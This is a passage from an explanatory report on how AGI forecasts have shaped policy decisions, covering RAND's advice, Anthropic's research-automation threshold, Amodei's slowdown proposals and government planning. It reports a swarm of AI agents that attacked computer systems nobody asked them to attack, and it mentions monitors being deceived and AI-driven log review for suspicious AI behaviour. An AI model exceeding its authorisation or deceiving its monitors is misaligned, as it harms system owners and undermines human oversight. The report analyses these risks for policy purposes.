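Partial preparation costs 3 units now and 9 after a warning. It does badly when AGI appears inside a company without any public sign. The planners therefore add monitoring for another 2 units, which gives officials the warning they would have missed. The amended plan is not the best in any of the three futures, but its cost is always within 5 units of the best plan's. But if a company deceived its monitors, the plan would cost 62 units. Planners can find that weakness in their search only if somebody includes deception among the assumptions. They also make rough probability judgments when they leave out futures they consider absurd.

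Planners have mostly used the method for water supply, flood protection and climate. No published study appears to have applied the full procedure to AGI policy. Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* recommends the wider family of methods for a period in which experts and decision-makers "are sure to be surprised". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), similarly aims for the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, for example by making the AI industry more resilient. It does not propose trying to win a race to AGI or to slow it down.

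The main obstacle to going further is that nobody has a tested model of how a policy such as a licensing law would affect the safety of AGI. A water agency, by contrast, can simulate a reservoir in a dry decade because engineers understand how reservoirs behave. Existing simulations of AI progress could supply part of a model for AGI policy, but researchers disagree about the most important parameters.

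### RAND's advice on timing

Sarma and colleagues recommend timing each kind of policy by the evidence most relevant to it, which for security policy is demonstrated capabilities. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so officials need access to models before release and staff who can test them. Officials also have to judge whether a capability matters in practice, since an attacker may face other barriers.

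Labour policy can respond to job losses, wages and productivity as they show up in the data. But legislators need years to create retraining programmes, stronger unemployment insurance and benefits that workers can take from job to job, so the RAND paper recommends preparing these in advance. This approach still assumes that disruption takes years. If AI took over a large share of office work at once, workers might have no comparable jobs to retrain for.

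The third part of the advice is to support research, infrastructure and training steadily, regardless of timelines, because stopping and restarting is expensive. But the case for steady support still depends partly on timelines. A doctoral programme that admits its first students in 2027 will produce researchers in the early 2030s, and its value depends on whether AI can do their work by then. Public money for AI research might also bring AGI sooner, which a government that wanted more time would see as a drawback.

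Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because most forecasts do not show what a decision would change. A minister cannot decide whether to pay for better security knowing only that there is a 20 per cent chance that spies will steal a leading AI model. If forecasters put the chance at 20 per cent with current security and 8 per cent with improved security, the improvement is worth buying when it costs less than 12 per cent of the loss from a theft.

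Such conditional questions need careful wording. Governments may tighten security because they have seen signs of an attack. Forecasters asked how likely theft is if security is tight might therefore give a higher probability, even if they believe that tight security makes theft less likely.

### Triggers for reconsidering a plan

A trigger is an observable event that makes planners reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but doubt that any event should set off a fixed response. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these. Thresholds are hard to specify years ahead, experts dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

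This is compatible with setting triggers if crossing one leads to a review instead of a fixed action. But officials can hold a review and then do nothing. An automatic response is harder to avoid, which matters most when the people who have to act would lose money by acting.

Reviews also have to be frequent enough to keep up with AI progress. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews. Sarma and colleagues want officials to track several indicators in real time if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

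### Whether under-preparing costs more than over-preparing

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid for testing facilities and expertise earlier than necessary, though both would have been useful in the meantime.

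The opposing argument is that preparation has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Early regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, block open-source developers and hamper defensive uses of AI. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries that researchers would otherwise have made. Sarma and colleagues add that people could use the asymmetry to justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

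Both arguments can be right, because "preparation" covers very different measures. A testing laboratory might resemble the 10-unit option in the example. A strict licensing law that cost 40 units would be worthwhile only if the chance of early AGI were above 40 per cent, even if the law prevented the whole loss. The asymmetry also weakens as spending rises. Suppose the chance of early AGI is 30 per cent and, if it came, the first 10 units of spending would prevent 60 units of loss and the next 10 another 20. The first 10 would save 18 units on average and the next 10 only 6, so only the first 10 would be worth spending.

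Sarma and colleagues look for measures that are useful under either view, such as building technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. On security, though, they accept the asymmetry and recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines.

### Anthropic's threshold decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling here means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute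 normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall pace of progress rather than what its current models had shown. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day earlier the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. This is the best-documented case of a decision based on an AI forecast, since the company's own rules allowed it to declare the threshold met on expectation alone.

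There are good reasons for a trigger to count expected progress as well as observed progress. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. Observations close to the threshold are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's later estimate of about two also had a wide margin of error. A trigger that counted only observed progress could therefore go off, or fail to, largely by chance.

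The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic losing to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. On this reading, the forecast is both a safety warning and a selling point to investors. It may still be correct, but readers have good reason to want evidence for it.

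It is less clear what the determination changed. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and risk reports with outside review. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them if other companies don't. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications", so outsiders cannot yet tell which measures it will take because of the forecast and which it would have taken anyway.

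In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the previous version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and subjective. It had already promised not to rely on that judgement alone and to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it applied that promise to Opus 4.6. This precaution came more from doubt about a measurement than from a forecast, and it did not depend on settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

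### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also used forecasts to argue for changes across the industry. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if scaling laws held for another year or two, the likely result was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He explained that companies such as Anthropic had so far mostly sought policies that kept options open, including transparency laws and chip export controls, because AI's radical effects were not yet visible.

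By September, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

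The proposal cites a forecast, but Amodei already had a short timeline in June, so the timeline alone does not explain the proposal. He also changed his mind about what a delay could achieve. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the cost example, this is like learning that preparation prevents most of the loss instead of a small part, which can change a decision even if the probability of early AGI stays the same.

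Anthropic committed to the first step in the September plan, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and has begun to do so. The other steps require coordination between companies and between governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would add risk assessments, audits and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause that month, partly because they expect China to be able to steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher. But the AI Futures Project had already recommended an international agreement in July, when it forecast later dates, so the new forecast mainly made its advice more urgent.

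Anthropic had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but so far it has had limited success. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside the company.

### Government planning

On 29 September, the same month as Amodei's first essay, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. However, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By that account, the White House had evidently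 not accepted the case for slowing down, and the timing alone does not show that Amodei's forecast influenced it.

Congress has required the Pentagon to plan for AGI. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 ordered it to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Lawfare explains that senior defence officials will forecast AI's development, assess rival countries' progress and plan for systems such as AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold add that these officials will write the department's policy for evaluating and governing such systems. Congress has thus asked for forecasts rather than acted on one. Sarma and colleagues mention a federal research hub on the AI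 workforce, whose work includes planning for several possible levels of impact.

In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published its scenarios for 2030, and the government founded what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute tests models before release, which is useful in many possible futures. But the scenarios cannot have been the original reason for the institute, because the task force it grew out of was already working before they were published.

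The European Union has used a forecast more explicitly. In a May 2025 speech about the EU's next long-term budget, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. She used this to argue for a budget that could respond faster. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine had both upset the existing budget, so the Commission might have proposed the same flexibility without any forecast about AI. Negele and colleagues use their own AGI forecast to advise governments to go much further and adopt a European preparedness plan.

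### Whether the decisions were better

The evidence that scenarios have changed government decisions is weaker still. US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, but he did not name any decision it had changed.

Nobody has shown that a forecast improved any of these decisions. Anthropic's determination is too recent to judge, and the outcome alone will not show whether it was a good decision. In the cost example, a planner who sees a 30 per cent chance of early AGI is right to prepare, even though the preparation will prove unnecessary 70 per cent of the time. Judging the forecast's contribution also requires knowing what the planner would have done without it, which organisations seldom record. They could do so with little effort by writing down, before they see a new forecast, what they intend to do and what probability would change their minds.
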